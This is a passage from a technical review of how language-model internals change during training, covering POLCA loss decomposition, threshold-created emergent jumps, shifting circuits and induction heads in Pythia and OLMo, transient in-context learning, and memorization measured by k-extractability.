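All these methods need somebody to choose a task or assume that each token's loss has one main drop. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) instead searches for groups of tokens whose loss changes at the same time, without specifying the skills in advance. Splitting the loss by token alone still misses some skills, because predicting one token may depend on several skills, and their separate drops blur together in its loss curve. The paper therefore also splits each token's loss by direction in weight space.

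A direction specifies how much each weight changes relative to the others. The movement from one checkpoint to the next is a sum of movements along many perpendicular directions, just as a walk across a city is a distance north plus a distance east. If learning to carry digits moves the weights mainly along one direction, the change in loss along that direction should show when the model learned to carry.

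Kangaslahti and colleagues chose directions along which the loss curves most sharply. At intervals through training, they computed the leading eigenvector of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, after removing the directions they already had. This gave 50 directions for their arithmetic model. They then estimated how much of each token's loss change came from movement along each direction, using a method they call POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation). For token $x$, direction $b$ and weights $\theta_t$ at checkpoint $t$, let $g_t(x)$ be the gradient (slope) of that token's loss and $m=\langle b,\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle$ the distance the weights moved along $b$. Then

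$$\mathrm{POLCA}(x,b;\theta_t)=\langle b,g_t(x)\rangle\,m+\frac{\lambda_t}{2}\,m^2\,\frac{\langle b,\,g_{t+1}(x)-g_t(x)\rangle}{\langle b,\,g_{t+1}(X)-g_t(X)\rangle}.$$

The first term is the slope of the token's loss along $b$ times the distance the weights move in that direction. If the loss falls by 2 nats per unit of distance and the weights move 0.01 units, that movement reduces the loss by 0.02 nats. The second term corrects for the slope changing as the weights move, though it makes little practical difference. In this term, $\lambda_t$ is the curvature of the loss over the whole dataset $X$, and the fraction scales it to the single token. (The fraction contains losses in the paper's main text, but gradients in the appendix derivation.)

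Adding up a token's POLCA values over time gives its projected loss along each direction. Kangaslahti and colleagues discarded directions along which the average projected loss rose, since these mostly reflect oscillation. For each remaining direction, they dropped the tokens whose projected loss increased, about 47% of tokens in the arithmetic task. They grouped the remaining tokens' projected loss curves with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that finds dense groups and sets outliers aside. If the projected loss of several tokens drops together, predicting them probably depends on the same skill.

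### What POLCA recovered

The arithmetic model had three layers and about 9.5 million weights. Kangaslahti and colleagues trained it for 10,000 steps to add pairs of three-digit numbers, and scored 5,000 output digits every 20 steps. Clustering the ordinary loss curves separated the digits by position but did not pick out the digits that need a carry. For example, the tens digit of 457 + 268 is 2 only because the ones column carries a 1.

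The table compares ways of splitting the loss. Purity is the highest share of carry digits in any one cluster. The last column shows the share of clusters that Kangaslahti and colleagues counted as having a breakthrough after step 1,000, when the average loss had flattened.

| Curves clustered | Purity for carrying | Clusters with a breakthrough after step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.514 | 0% |
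| Loss split by individual weights | 0.792 | 1.9% |
| POLCA along random directions | 0.902 | 3.1% |
| POLCA without the curvature correction | 0.948 | 30.7% |
| POLCA | 0.973 | 35.5% |

If the digits in the sums are random, a little under half of the tens and hundreds digits need a carry, so a purity of 0.514 is hardly better than chance. POLCA's purest cluster also contained 74% of the carry digits, not counting outliers. Some of its advantage comes from picking the best of up to 50 sets of clusters, while the ordinary loss gives only one. Random directions had the same advantage and came fairly close to POLCA on purity, but they found few breakthroughs after step 1,000. The choice of direction therefore matters much more for the timing result than for purity.

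That timing result is less solid than the purity result. Kangaslahti and colleagues date the start of a breakthrough in a curve $f$ to the step $t$ that maximizes

$$[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)]-[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)],$$

with $\Delta=100$ steps. Every curve has such a maximum, even if it contains no sudden change, so the formula gives a date without testing whether there was a breakthrough. For a falling loss, moreover, the formula as printed gives the point where the drop levels off, not where it begins. Some clusters counted as late may have started dropping before step 1,000. The random directions suggest that noise alone would not produce a figure as high as 35.5%, but the true share of sudden late drops could be a good deal lower.

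For natural language, Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a three-layer model with 40 million weights on English Wikipedia for 14,000 steps. They removed four of their 30 directions because the average projected loss rose. Of the remaining 26, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description. One cluster contained predictions of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another contained appositives, which are noun phrases that rename the noun before them. Its projected loss moved opposite to that of a cluster of similar noun phrases, such as items in a list. The projected loss of some clusters dropped suddenly while the ordinary loss on the same tokens stayed smooth. Clustering the ordinary loss showed breakthroughs only very early in training.

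These breakthroughs were late only relative to the models' loss curves. Step 1,000 is a tenth of the way through the arithmetic run, and the entire Wikipedia run used 115 million tokens, about as many as Pythia processes in 55 steps. Kangaslahti and colleagues note that larger models would probably need sparser checkpoints, which would weaken the signal for clustering. Pythia's late checkpoints are 50 times as many steps apart as the measurements in the arithmetic run.

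A breakthrough along one direction also may not change the model's behaviour qualitatively. If a token's projected loss drops sharply while its total loss stays smooth, movement along other directions must have offset the drop, and the probability the model gives to the correct token changed only gradually. POLCA may then show when a mechanism formed inside the model, even though a user would see no sudden change.

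### How a pass-or-fail score creates a jump

The opposite mistake is to see a jump where the model improved steadily. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, examined claims that large models suddenly gain abilities that smaller ones lack. If a model's loss per token is $\ell$ and errors on different tokens are independent, its chance of getting all $K$ tokens of an answer right is

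$$\text{accuracy}\approx e^{-K\ell}.$$

For a five-token answer, a loss of 1 nat per token gives an exact-match accuracy of 0.7%. Halving the loss four times raises accuracy to 8%, 29%, 54% and then 73%. The expected number of wrong tokens falls more evenly, from 3.2 to 2.0, 1.1, 0.6 and 0.3. A small test can make the learning look even more sudden, because a model with 0.7% accuracy has about an even chance of getting all of 100 questions wrong and appearing to have no ability.

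Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether apparent jumps in ability depend on the score used. They gave two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition to four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion weights. On longer answers, exact-match accuracy jumped with model size. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of changes needed to correct an answer, improvement was gradual. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance on exact match. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, more than 92% of the claimed sudden abilities appeared under two scores, exact match and multiple choice, neither of which gives partial credit. They also produced apparent jumps in image models by choosing a harsh enough score.

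These experiments compared models of different sizes, but the same arithmetic applies to checkpoints. Suppose the loss on an answer falls by only 0.01 nats per token late in training. Accuracy on five-token answers rises by a factor of about 1.05, say from 50% to 52.6%. With the same drop in loss per token, the chance of reproducing a 50-token passage exactly rises by a factor of about 1.65, so tests of exact memorization are especially prone to this effect.

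Schaeffer and colleagues do not rule out real jumps. Their mathematical model assumes that the loss on a task's tokens falls smoothly, and they base this on the smooth decline in loss as models get larger. But that decline is an average over all kinds of text, and work on individual tokens shows that a smooth average can hide sharp drops. The assumption therefore has to be checked for each task, as they did for arithmetic.

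### Telling the two apart

Averaging explains why the loss on a group of tokens can drop sharply when the overall loss does not. Thresholding explains why a score can jump when the loss on the tested tokens falls steadily. Both can happen in the same run, so researchers need to measure the loss on the task's own tokens at closely spaced checkpoints. Other measurements can help:

| Measurement | If the score created the jump | If the model learned suddenly |
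|---|---|---|
| Loss on the correct answer's tokens | Falls steadily through the jump | Drops when the score jumps |
| Score with partial credit | Rises steadily | Still jumps |
| More test questions | Accuracy before the jump turns out to be above chance | Accuracy before the jump stays at chance |
| Answers of different lengths | Longer answers jump later | All lengths jump at about the same time |

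*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also recommends varying the prompts and looking for internal measures that change before the visible jump. An average over a whole task can hide sudden learning too, so a separate curve for each question shows it better than one curve for the whole test.

Some apparent thresholds remain even when a continuous score replaces accuracy. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested checkpoints of models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, accuracy stayed at chance until the training loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed gradually. The probability of the correct choice, a continuous score, began to improve at the same point. The checkpoints were 43 billion tokens apart, so the data could not have shown a sudden change. Du and colleagues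 also found that models of different sizes had about the same scores on 12 benchmarks when their loss was the same. If that also holds within a single training run, scores on broad benchmarks should barely change while the loss is nearly flat, though rarer skills could still change.

The random seed also matters. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) reset the last attention layer and the output layer of a trained language model with half a billion weights, then continued training it on a mix of news and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times with different seeds. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mix, some runs learned to answer in the multiple-choice format and others stayed near 0% accuracy. The runs fell into two groups by loss as well as by accuracy, so thresholding can't explain the split. In small models trained to add, the share of successful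 runs rose gradually with model size, even though each model either succeeded or failed.

Zhao and colleagues varied model size and data rather than training time, but their result suggests that a skill that appears suddenly in one run might appear at another step, or not at all, with a different seed. Wang and colleagues found much more consistent timing for individual tokens of ordinary text. This may be because their tokens came from the same kind of text as the training data, whereas Zhao's small models were close to the limit of what they could learn. Late in training, skills near that limit seem the most likely to differ between seeds, but few public suites include enough seeds to check this.

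## Attention heads that change jobs while the task score holds

Researchers check whether a task has moved to different components while its score held by finding the task's circuit at many checkpoints and comparing the results. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues did this for four tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024). For the 6.9B and 12B models, they measured only the task scores because finding circuits would have taken too much computation. They studied only Pythia because some OLMo checkpoints were missing at the time.

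### Four tasks and their circuits

The tasks are simple enough for small models to learn.

| Task | Example prompt | What the model should prefer | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | "Mary" over "John" | 70 |
| Gendered pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | "he" over "she" | 70 |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | 33 or more over 32 or less | 200 |
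| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "are" over "is" | 200 |

For the first two tasks, the score is the difference between the model's raw scores for the two answers, before it converts them into probabilities. For the other two, it is the total probability of the valid answers minus the total for the invalid ones. All four scores are continuous, so they avoid the false jumps that pass-or-fail scoring can create.

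To find a circuit, Tigges and colleagues treat the model as a network whose nodes are attention heads and feed-forward layers, and whose edges carry one node's output to another. They pair each prompt with a corrupted version that calls for a different answer, such as the John and Mary sentence with Mary giving the drink. An edge matters if the score changes when that edge carries the signal from the corrupted prompt. Testing every edge separately would be too slow at so many checkpoints, so they estimate all the effects at once from gradients. They then take the edges with the largest effects and search for the smallest set, up to 5% of the model's edges, that preserves at least 80% of the model's score when every other edge carries the corrupted signal.

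Because of the 80% cutoff, a head just inside the circuit at one checkpoint can fall just outside it at the next even if its behavior barely changes. The method also doesn't guarantee a complete circuit, so it may leave out heads that could do the same work.

Models of different sizes learned each task after roughly the same number of tokens, and their scores then held steady or rose, apart from small dips. Only the weakest model, Pythia-70M, declined markedly, on subject-verb agreement near the end of training.

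### Two heads in Pythia-160M

In the indirect-object task, a name-mover head attends to the right name and copies it to the end of the sentence. A successor head raises the probability of the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", which helps with the greater-than task. Tigges and colleagues scored the heads of Pythia-160M for these behaviours throughout training. They label each head by its layer and its position within that layer, both counted from zero.

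Head (4,6) became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Head (5,9), the model's main successor head, lost that behaviour towards the end of training as head (11,0) gained it. The score on the greater-than task did not fall.

Each step processes 2,097,152 tokens, so 4 billion tokens is about step 1,900 and 30 billion is about step 14,300. The name mover head therefore lost its role only 10% of the way through the run, when the learning rate was still 98% of its peak. Of the two changes, only the exchange between (5,9) and (11,0) happened late.

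It is less clear how abrupt either change was, because the role scores are based on pass-or-fail tests. The name-mover score is the share of samples in which the head, if it attended entirely to a name, would place that name among its top five tokens. The successor score is the share of pairs in which the head raises the correct next item more than any other item in the test set. These scores can fall quickly while a head's weights drift slowly. They also measure what a head would write, not how much the model relies on it.

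### The procedure outlasts its parts

Tigges and colleagues worked out how Pythia-160M performs the indirect-object task at the end of training. Induction heads detect that "John" occurs twice (larger models also use duplicate-token heads, which attend from a word to its earlier occurrence). S-inhibition heads use this signal to reduce the name movers' attention to the repeated name, which is the subject of the sentence. The name movers then copy "Mary", and copy-suppression heads lower the score of "John".

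They then tested whether earlier checkpoints used the same procedure. For each stage, they divided the effect of switching off the known types of head by the effect of switching off all the heads that could feed that stage. If another kind of head had taken over, the ratio would have dropped. It stayed roughly level once the circuit had formed, generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. This held for models from 160 million to 2.8 billion weights, tested at every checkpoint for the smallest and about a third of the checkpoints for the rest.

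This is good evidence that the procedure persisted, since the ratio would change if the model switched to a different method but not if different heads carried out the same one. However, with a ratio of 50%, other mechanisms may also contribute, and the analysis covers only the indirect-object task. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks, which allow more ways to reach an answer, may behave differently.

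The set of components in each circuit changed much more. Tigges and colleagues compared circuits using Jaccard similarity, the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 20 components with 15 in common have a similarity of 15/25, or 0.6. Similarity to the final circuit rose during training, but it fluctuated as components swapped in and out at every checkpoint. Larger models had steadier circuits in a smoothed comparison with earlier checkpoints. The gendered-pronoun circuit changed substantially even late in training.

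Some of this churn probably comes from the cutoff. When Tigges and colleagues weighted edges by importance, the curves became smoother, as one would expect if many of the swaps involved minor components. Circuit size also varied widely between checkpoints, with no clear pattern by model or task. The pronoun circuits came from 70 prompts, and finding the circuit twice at one checkpoint with different prompts would be a useful control. Without that control, the late pronoun result is weaker evidence of reorganization than the exchange of successor heads.

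### Could self-repair keep the score steady?

In self-repair, later components of a trained model partly compensate when researchers switch off an earlier one. This happens during a single pass through the model, with no change to the weights. Copy-suppression heads can do this because they lower the probability of a word that earlier layers already predict strongly. If a researcher weakens those earlier predictions, the heads lower the word's probability less, so the final output changes less than it otherwise would.

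Something similar could limit the effect of a head's change on the loss during training. If head (5,9) drifted away from its role, head (11,0), six layers later, might compensate immediately, so the loss would barely rise and training would do little to restore (5,9). Alternatively, thousands of weight updates could have strengthened (11,0) without any immediate compensation. Tigges and colleagues call self-repair plausible and leave the mechanism to future work. One test would be to switch off (5,9) at a checkpoint before the exchange and see whether (11,0) immediately contributes more.

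Self-repair also makes circuits harder to find. Switching off a head that has a backup does little damage, so a researcher may underestimate how much the model normally uses that head.

### Subject-verb agreement across eleven models

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, examined one of these tasks in more detail, using Pythia-1B and ten Pythia-410M models trained from different seeds. Their test sentences put a noun between subject and verb, as in "The keys to the cabinet". They measure a model's preference with the agreement gap $G$, the average logarithm of the probability of the verb that fits the sentence divided by the probability of the other verb. Let $G^{b}$ be the gap on the original sentences and $G^{s}$ the gap, for the same two verbs, after changing the subject's number. For a set of components $C$,

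$$\mathrm{Nec}(C)=\frac{G^{b}-G^{C\leftarrow \mathrm{avg}}}{G^{b}},\qquad
\mathrm{Suff}(C)=\frac{G^{b}-G^{C\leftarrow s}}{G^{b}-G^{s}}.$$

Necessity is the share of the gap that disappears when circuit $C$ gives its average output for every sentence. Sufficiency is how far the model moves towards the opposite verb when $C$ receives the values it would have for the changed subject. At the end of Pythia-1B's training, the gap is 3.48. Averaging the output of a circuit of 18 neurons and one head reduces the gap to 0.76, a necessity of 78%. Swapping in the values for the changed subject moves it to −2.29, a sufficiency of 83%.

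The models learned subject-verb agreement by step 2,000, within the first 2% of training. At that point, heads (15,7) and (15,2) carried the subject's number to the verb in Pythia-1B. By step 18,000, only 13% of the way through the run, head (13,7) had become the most important, and it remained so to the end of training, with (15,2) as a weaker second channel. Many of the neurons involved gradually switched from working with (15,7) to working with (13,7). This is better evidence of a handover than role scores, because Yao and colleagues intervened on the heads and measured the effect on the verb.

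None of the eleven models had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 and step 143,000. This comparison spans almost the whole run, so the heads could have changed well before the loss flattened.

The number of neurons that carried at least half of the effect at the subject generally shrank until about halfway through training and then levelled off. In Pythia-1B it was 42 at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. Yao and colleagues interpolated these counts between powers of two, which may explain some of the swing. Of the 21 neurons at step 18,000, 20 were still in the set at step 50,000 and 18 at the end of training.

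The clearest late changes happened during loss spikes, not while the loss was flat. In two of the 410M models, the neuron count rebounded sharply at about steps 83,000 and 123,000, exactly when their loss spiked. Kishino and colleagues left two 410M seeds with loss spikes out of their distance measurements, presumably the same ones.

The models' behaviour also changed slightly. Pythia-1B's accuracy fell from 99.0% at step 2,000 to 94.8% at the end (from about 190 to 182 of the 192 test pairs), even though its average agreement gap rose from 3.21 to 3.48. The remaining errors occurred when a noun between the subject and verb differed in number from the subject. The median accuracy of the 410M models fell from 96.9% to 91.7%. The final models were slightly more confident on average but more easily misled by the nearest noun.

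Yao and colleagues propose an explanation for the reorganization but have not tested it. They suggest that training first builds a circuit from whatever features happen to be useful, and that this diffuse circuit then helps a smaller, more specialized one form.

### Induction heads form early, then change places

An induction head continues a repeated pattern. If "A B" occurred earlier in the text and "A" has just appeared again, the head attends to "B" and raises the probability that it comes next. This is an important part of in-context learning, the use of information in the prompt that the model did not store in its weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports that in the original study these heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, or about steps 1,200 to 2,400 of a Pythia run, together with a small bump in the training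 loss. Tigges and colleagues likewise found that induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens in most Pythia sizes.

We can infer little from this early timing about whether the same heads keep the role. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) tracked them in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, using at most ten widely spaced checkpoints per model. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward blocks, so it uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion weights per token. Xu fed the models 2,000 sequences of random tokens containing a repeated pattern, and counted a head as an induction head if it gave the correct earlier token at least 50 times as much attention as a baseline position.

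The first induction heads appeared at about 6 billion tokens in Pythia and 10 billion in OLMo, and were already present in OLMoE at its earliest checkpoint, at 20 billion. The sets of induction heads at that point and at the end of training had a Jaccard similarity of 0.33 in Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE. The similarity stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 when the 50-fold threshold was set anywhere from 30 to 100. Some heads changed far too much to have merely drifted across the threshold. OLMoE's two strongest early heads fell from 165 and 156 times the baseline to 3 and 1 times. In OLMo, by contrast, the set only gained heads.

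Xu then switched off heads to test whether those that had lost the pattern still mattered. Some of these had become attention sinks, which put most of their attention on the first token regardless of the text. Others had become duplicate-token heads, which find a token's earlier occurrence, a step that induction needs.

| Heads switched off | What they had become by the end | Change in accuracy when they first formed (points) | Change in accuracy at the end (points) |
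|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia: early induction heads that faded | Attention sinks | −10.2 | +0.3 |
| OLMoE: early induction heads that faded | Mixed | −10.3 | −4.0 |
| OLMoE: (6,1) alone | Duplicate-token head | – | −3.1 |
| OLMoE: (10,2) alone | Attention sink | – | −0.3 |
| OLMoE: (3,15), never an induction head | Duplicate-token head | – | −3.2 |

The Pythia heads had left the circuit, whereas OLMoE's (6,1) had changed roles within it. A researcher who looked only for the induction pattern would wrongly conclude that the model no longer used (6,1). Accuracy on this test was only about 4–5% at the end, so a 3-point drop is large. Randomly chosen heads could also cause swings of several points, so Xu compared each effect with four to eight random controls.

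It is harder to say how much of this happened late, because Xu's last two Pythia checkpoints are at steps 38,000 and 143,000. All of Pythia's final induction heads had passed the threshold by step 38,000. OLMoE had all of its final induction heads about a third of the way through training, but OLMo didn't until the last checkpoint. One of OLMo's final heads had risen from 1 to 56 times the baseline, only just enough to count. Between Pythia's last two checkpoints, the share of its 128 heads that acted as attention sinks grew from 46% to 58%, an increase of about 15 heads, so some heads were still changing roles after the first quarter of the run. Xu used only one seed per model and expects the particular heads that fade to differ between runs.

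Attention heads do not always change jobs. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), also by Xu, followed a model with 124 million weights through 17,600 steps on one collection of web text and then 8,000 steps on a similar one. All five induction heads present at the switch kept their role. That model had much less time to change than a Pythia model does after its induction heads form.

### Circuits for facts and labels in OLMo

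Evidence from larger OLMo models also points to continuing change, mostly before the final stretch of training. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested the 7B OLMo model on 160 facts, such as the capital of Canada, at 40 checkpoints between 20 billion and 838 billion tokens, and again at the end of training, at roughly 2.7 trillion tokens. For each predicted token, they traced backwards through the model to find which heads and feed-forward layers contributed. They sorted these components by whether each one helped with text in general, with the subject and answer, with one type of fact, or with single facts.

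Accuracy on facts about places reached 80% after about 100 billion tokens, and on facts about people after nearly 300 billion. The number of heads active in at least one role rose from 113 to 423 of the model's 1,024. Heads for general text were fairly consistent with those in the final model, while heads for single facts changed most. Even at the last checkpoint before the final model, the Jaccard similarity between its single-fact heads and the final model's was 0.2. If each set had 99 heads, the number Hakimi and colleagues report after the growth, the two sets would share about 33.

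The checkpoint behind that figure is at 838 billion tokens, less than a third of the way through the run and almost 1.9 trillion tokens before the final model. The result shows that these roles were far from settled at that point, but it cannot show how fast they changed near the end.

The feed-forward layers looked steadier than the heads, but Hakimi and colleagues caution that this may be because their method treats each layer's feed-forward block as one unit. Some neurons in a block could change roles while the block as a whole still counted as general. Yao and colleagues did find such changes among neurons.

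*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) examined circuits at ten checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, eight from the main stage of pretraining and two from mid-training. It measured how consistently a task's circuit reuses the same components. This consistency was highest, at 44–67%, in the first 32 billion tokens, then fell, mostly between 76 billion and 399 billion tokens, about 2% and 10% of the way through the main stage. Several task scores jumped when mid-training began, which the paper attributes to the new data mix. The paper also compared each circuit with a random set of components of equal size. On a multiple-choice task during mid-training, removing the random set did as much damage as removing the circuit when each contained 10% of the components. The circuit clearly mattered more only at 30%. A change in which components make up a small circuit may therefore mean little unless removing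 the circuit does more damage than removing a random set of the same size.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) found a change in behaviour somewhat later in training. Its prompts contain labelled examples, and the model should copy a label that recurs but give no label when each has appeared only once. OLMo 2 1B copied recurring labels from the first checkpoint tested. On the 30 prompts that called for no label, it wrongly gave one 18 times at about 315 billion tokens and 4 times at 839 billion, a drop too large to be chance. The next two checkpoints had 1 and 5 errors, a difference that could easily be noise. The change came between about 8% and 21% of the way through the 1B model's pretraining, so even this skill did not develop late. The 7B model already gave no label on most such prompts at 42 billion tokens.

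### Following features with crosscoders

Individual neurons and heads often take part in several tasks, so some researchers track features instead. A feature is a pattern in a model's internal activity that responds to something recognizable, such as plural nouns. Barez and colleagues explain that features are hard to track over training because two checkpoints can represent the same thing in different directions, so a detector fitted to one works less well on the other.

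A crosscoder learns one list of features for several checkpoints at once, but gives each feature a separate direction in each checkpoint. If a feature helps reconstruct the activity of only one checkpoint, it probably appeared or disappeared between checkpoints. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) trained crosscoders on pairs and triplets of checkpoints and estimated how much each feature affected the model's answers on grammar tests. In Pythia, features that responded to particular tokens gave way to broader ones, such as a detector for nouns formed from verbs, and this continued after accuracy on the tests levelled off. By 286 billion tokens, some low-level features had faded and those for grammatical categories had grown stronger.

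The change in features is consistent with Yao's finding that the circuit for agreement keeps reorganizing after the model has learned the task. But the Pythia comparison used checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, so a change between the last two could have happened at almost any point in training. Accuracy on simple grammar levels off early, so a change after that point could still have happened early in training.

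Crosscoders may also be too imprecise for late training. Replacing a model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction raised the loss by up to about 0.2 in most cases, and by around 0.35 when the checkpoints were further apart. Open-1B's loss fell by 0.05 nats over the second half of its training. A crosscoder can still detect a strong feature that appears or vanishes, but it could easily miss the features behind such a small improvement.

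Barez and colleagues describe work in which feature directions kept drifting after their meaning was established, then stabilized. In another study they cite, some induction heads turned into function-vector heads, which represent the task demonstrated by a few examples in the prompt and become the main mechanism for learning from such examples. Both findings support the idea that a component's job may change between checkpoints.

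### In-context learning that fades

In all these cases, the model kept most of its ability while the parts that produce it changed. In-context learning, however, can disappear during training. The clearest examples come from small models trained on artificial data, where researchers control whether the model can answer from the prompt, from memory or from both.

*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) trained models on sequences of labeled examples. The models could find the correct label in the sequence or recall it from their weights. In-context learning emerged first, then slowly gave way to recall from the weights while the training loss kept falling. This happened even when the prompt always contained the information needed to answer. Earlier experiments in the same setting had stopped after 500,000 steps, before in-context learning peaked, so it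 had looked permanent.

*Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) reproduced the effect and offered an explanation. Its models learned to predict sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before it. A model can work out a new sequence's rules from the sequence itself, or recall rules it met during training. Recall fits the training data better but takes longer to learn. As the models slowly shifted from working out rules to recalling them, the training loss fell gently, while performance on sequences with unfamiliar rules got much worse. The paper also found neurons that stored particular rules in the later phase, but none in the earlier one.

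This qualitative shift happens while the loss improves slowly, but it depends on a training set where recall helps. Ordinary text constantly introduces new names, quotations and documents, so copying from context should remain useful.

*Dual Process Learning* (2024) tested Pythia-1.4B, a public model, on syllogisms every 5,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 141,000. With common tokens, accuracy kept improving until it was nearly perfect. With tokens the model had never seen, accuracy spiked and then fell below chance. This is some evidence that the model could briefly use the form of an argument regardless of its words, and later lost that ability. The average loss didn't reflect this change because the unseen tokens don't appear in the training text. The result comes from one task and three trials, and it doesn't mean that in-context learning as a whole fades in Pythia.

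Xu's figures also suggest that Pythia 1B got worse at a simpler skill, induction, though he describes it as a stable ability carried by changing heads. At the checkpoint where the model's induction heads formed, switching off the group that later faded lowered accuracy by 10.2 points, so accuracy must have been at least 10.2% at the time. By the end it was only about 4–5%. The model had therefore lost more than half of its accuracy at continuing patterns of random tokens, which resemble almost nothing in ordinary text. Xu's test batch is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation, but his checkpoints are too sparse to show when after step 3,000 the decline happened.

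## Memorized passages that appear, persist and disappear

Language models can reproduce some of their training text word for word, which worries developers because the text may be private or under copyright. Memorized passages are also useful for comparing checkpoints, because researchers can check a model's output against the exact text it trained on. In the Pythia models, the set of memorized passages grows slowly and keeps changing until the end of training. Most of the passages that drop out late seem to narrowly fail a strict test for memorization rather than being forgotten.

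### What counts as memorized

*Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard test for memorization, called k-extractability. A passage is k-extractable if it occurs in the training data and the model, given k tokens of it, reproduces the next k tokens exactly under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Testing whole documents at several checkpoints would take more computation than training the models, so Biderman and colleagues set k to 32 and used only the first 64 tokens of each training sequence.

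They also compute a memorization score, the share of the 32 generated tokens $G_i$ that match the true tokens $S_i$:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{32}\sum_{i=1}^{32}\mathbf{1}[G_i=S_i].$$

A passage is extractable only if its score is 1. In one ten-token illustration, the true text is "Jane Doe and she lives in the United States" and the model writes "John Doe and he lives in the United Kingdom". The model gets seven of the ten tokens right, so the score is 0.7, but the passage counts as not memorized, just as it would if every token were wrong.

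This makes extractability a threshold like exact-match accuracy, and having 32 tokens to get right makes it a steep one. With independent errors, the chances are:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of reproducing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 19% |
| 0.98 | 52% |
| 0.99 | 72% |

If the chance of getting each token right in a 32-token passage falls from 0.98 to 0.97, and errors are independent, the chance of reproducing the whole passage falls from 52% to 38%. More than a quarter of the memorized passages would then seem forgotten, although the model gets only one more token in a hundred wrong. In practice, errors cluster in particular passages, which weakens the effect. Greedy generation can also turn a small change in probability into an error. If the correct token's probability falls from 0.41 to 0.40 while its closest competitor's rises from 0.40 to 0.41, the model outputs the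 wrong token.

### Does the position of a passage matter?

In the Pythia paper, Biderman and colleagues concluded that memorized passages are spread evenly through the training data and that training order has little effect on memorization. They had expected models to memorize more of the text seen late in training, because the models would have less time to absorb it into more general knowledge. But when the researchers counted the passages that the finished 12B model could reproduce in each group of 512 training sequences, the counts closely followed a Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently at a constant average rate.

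This result describes where the finished model's memorized passages sit in the data, not when the model became able to reproduce them. The test is also not very sensitive to trends, because it pools the counts from all the groups and ignores their order. If a group contained five memorized passages on average, and the last tenth of the data had a rate 20% higher than the rest, the variance of the pooled counts would rise by less than 2%, which would be hard to see on the plot.

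Position may also matter little because most memorized text has no single position. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, found that 94% of the passages memorized by Pythia-6.9B occur at least once in every 5 million training sequences, or about 30 times over a full run. They read through the remaining 6% by hand and sorted them into four types:

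| Type | Share of the rare passages | What the passages contain |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 54% | Standard text whose variable parts usually appear in the prompt |
| Variation | 21% | Text that differs in spacing, punctuation or wording from more common text |
| Induction | 17% | Number sequences, repetition and other patterns that the model can continue |
| Composition | 8% | Common patterns combined by a rule that the prompt supplies |

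In these cases, either an exact text search had undercounted the copies, or the model could already produce the passage before training on it.

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) tested whether a model can complete passages that were removed from its training data. They took the OLMo 2 1B checkpoint at step 90,000 and looked for training documents in which the model, given 25 tokens, produced the next 25 exactly. Many were software licences and other boilerplate, such as an invitation to search a genealogy site for relatives with a particular surname. They chose 1,000 of these passages, removed every exact copy from the training data, and trained the model again from scratch. The new model still completed 74.4% of them. Licences with a different year or name presumably remained in the data, so the model could learn the template without seeing the exact passage. The extraction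 test therefore counts as memorized a good deal of text that the model could complete without having seen it.

### Predicting the final model's memorized text

Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues asked whether a developer could detect unwanted memorization early enough to stop a training run. They tested seven roughly evenly spaced checkpoints of the two largest Pythia models, using only the first 23 million training sequences, which all of these checkpoints had already seen. They treated the list of passages each checkpoint could reproduce as a forecast of the final model's list. Precision is the share of the checkpoint's list that the final model can also reproduce, so one minus precision is the share lost by the end. Recall is the share of the final list that the checkpoint could already reproduce.

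| Approximate step | Precision, 6.9B | Recall, 6.9B | Precision, 12B | Recall, 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22,500 | 0.919 | 0.513 | 0.918 | 0.500 |
| 43,000 | 0.913 | 0.587 | 0.915 | 0.575 |
| 63,500 | 0.910 | 0.658 | 0.913 | 0.641 |
| 83,000 | 0.910 | 0.721 | 0.911 | 0.711 |
| 102,500 | 0.915 | 0.816 | 0.916 | 0.809 |
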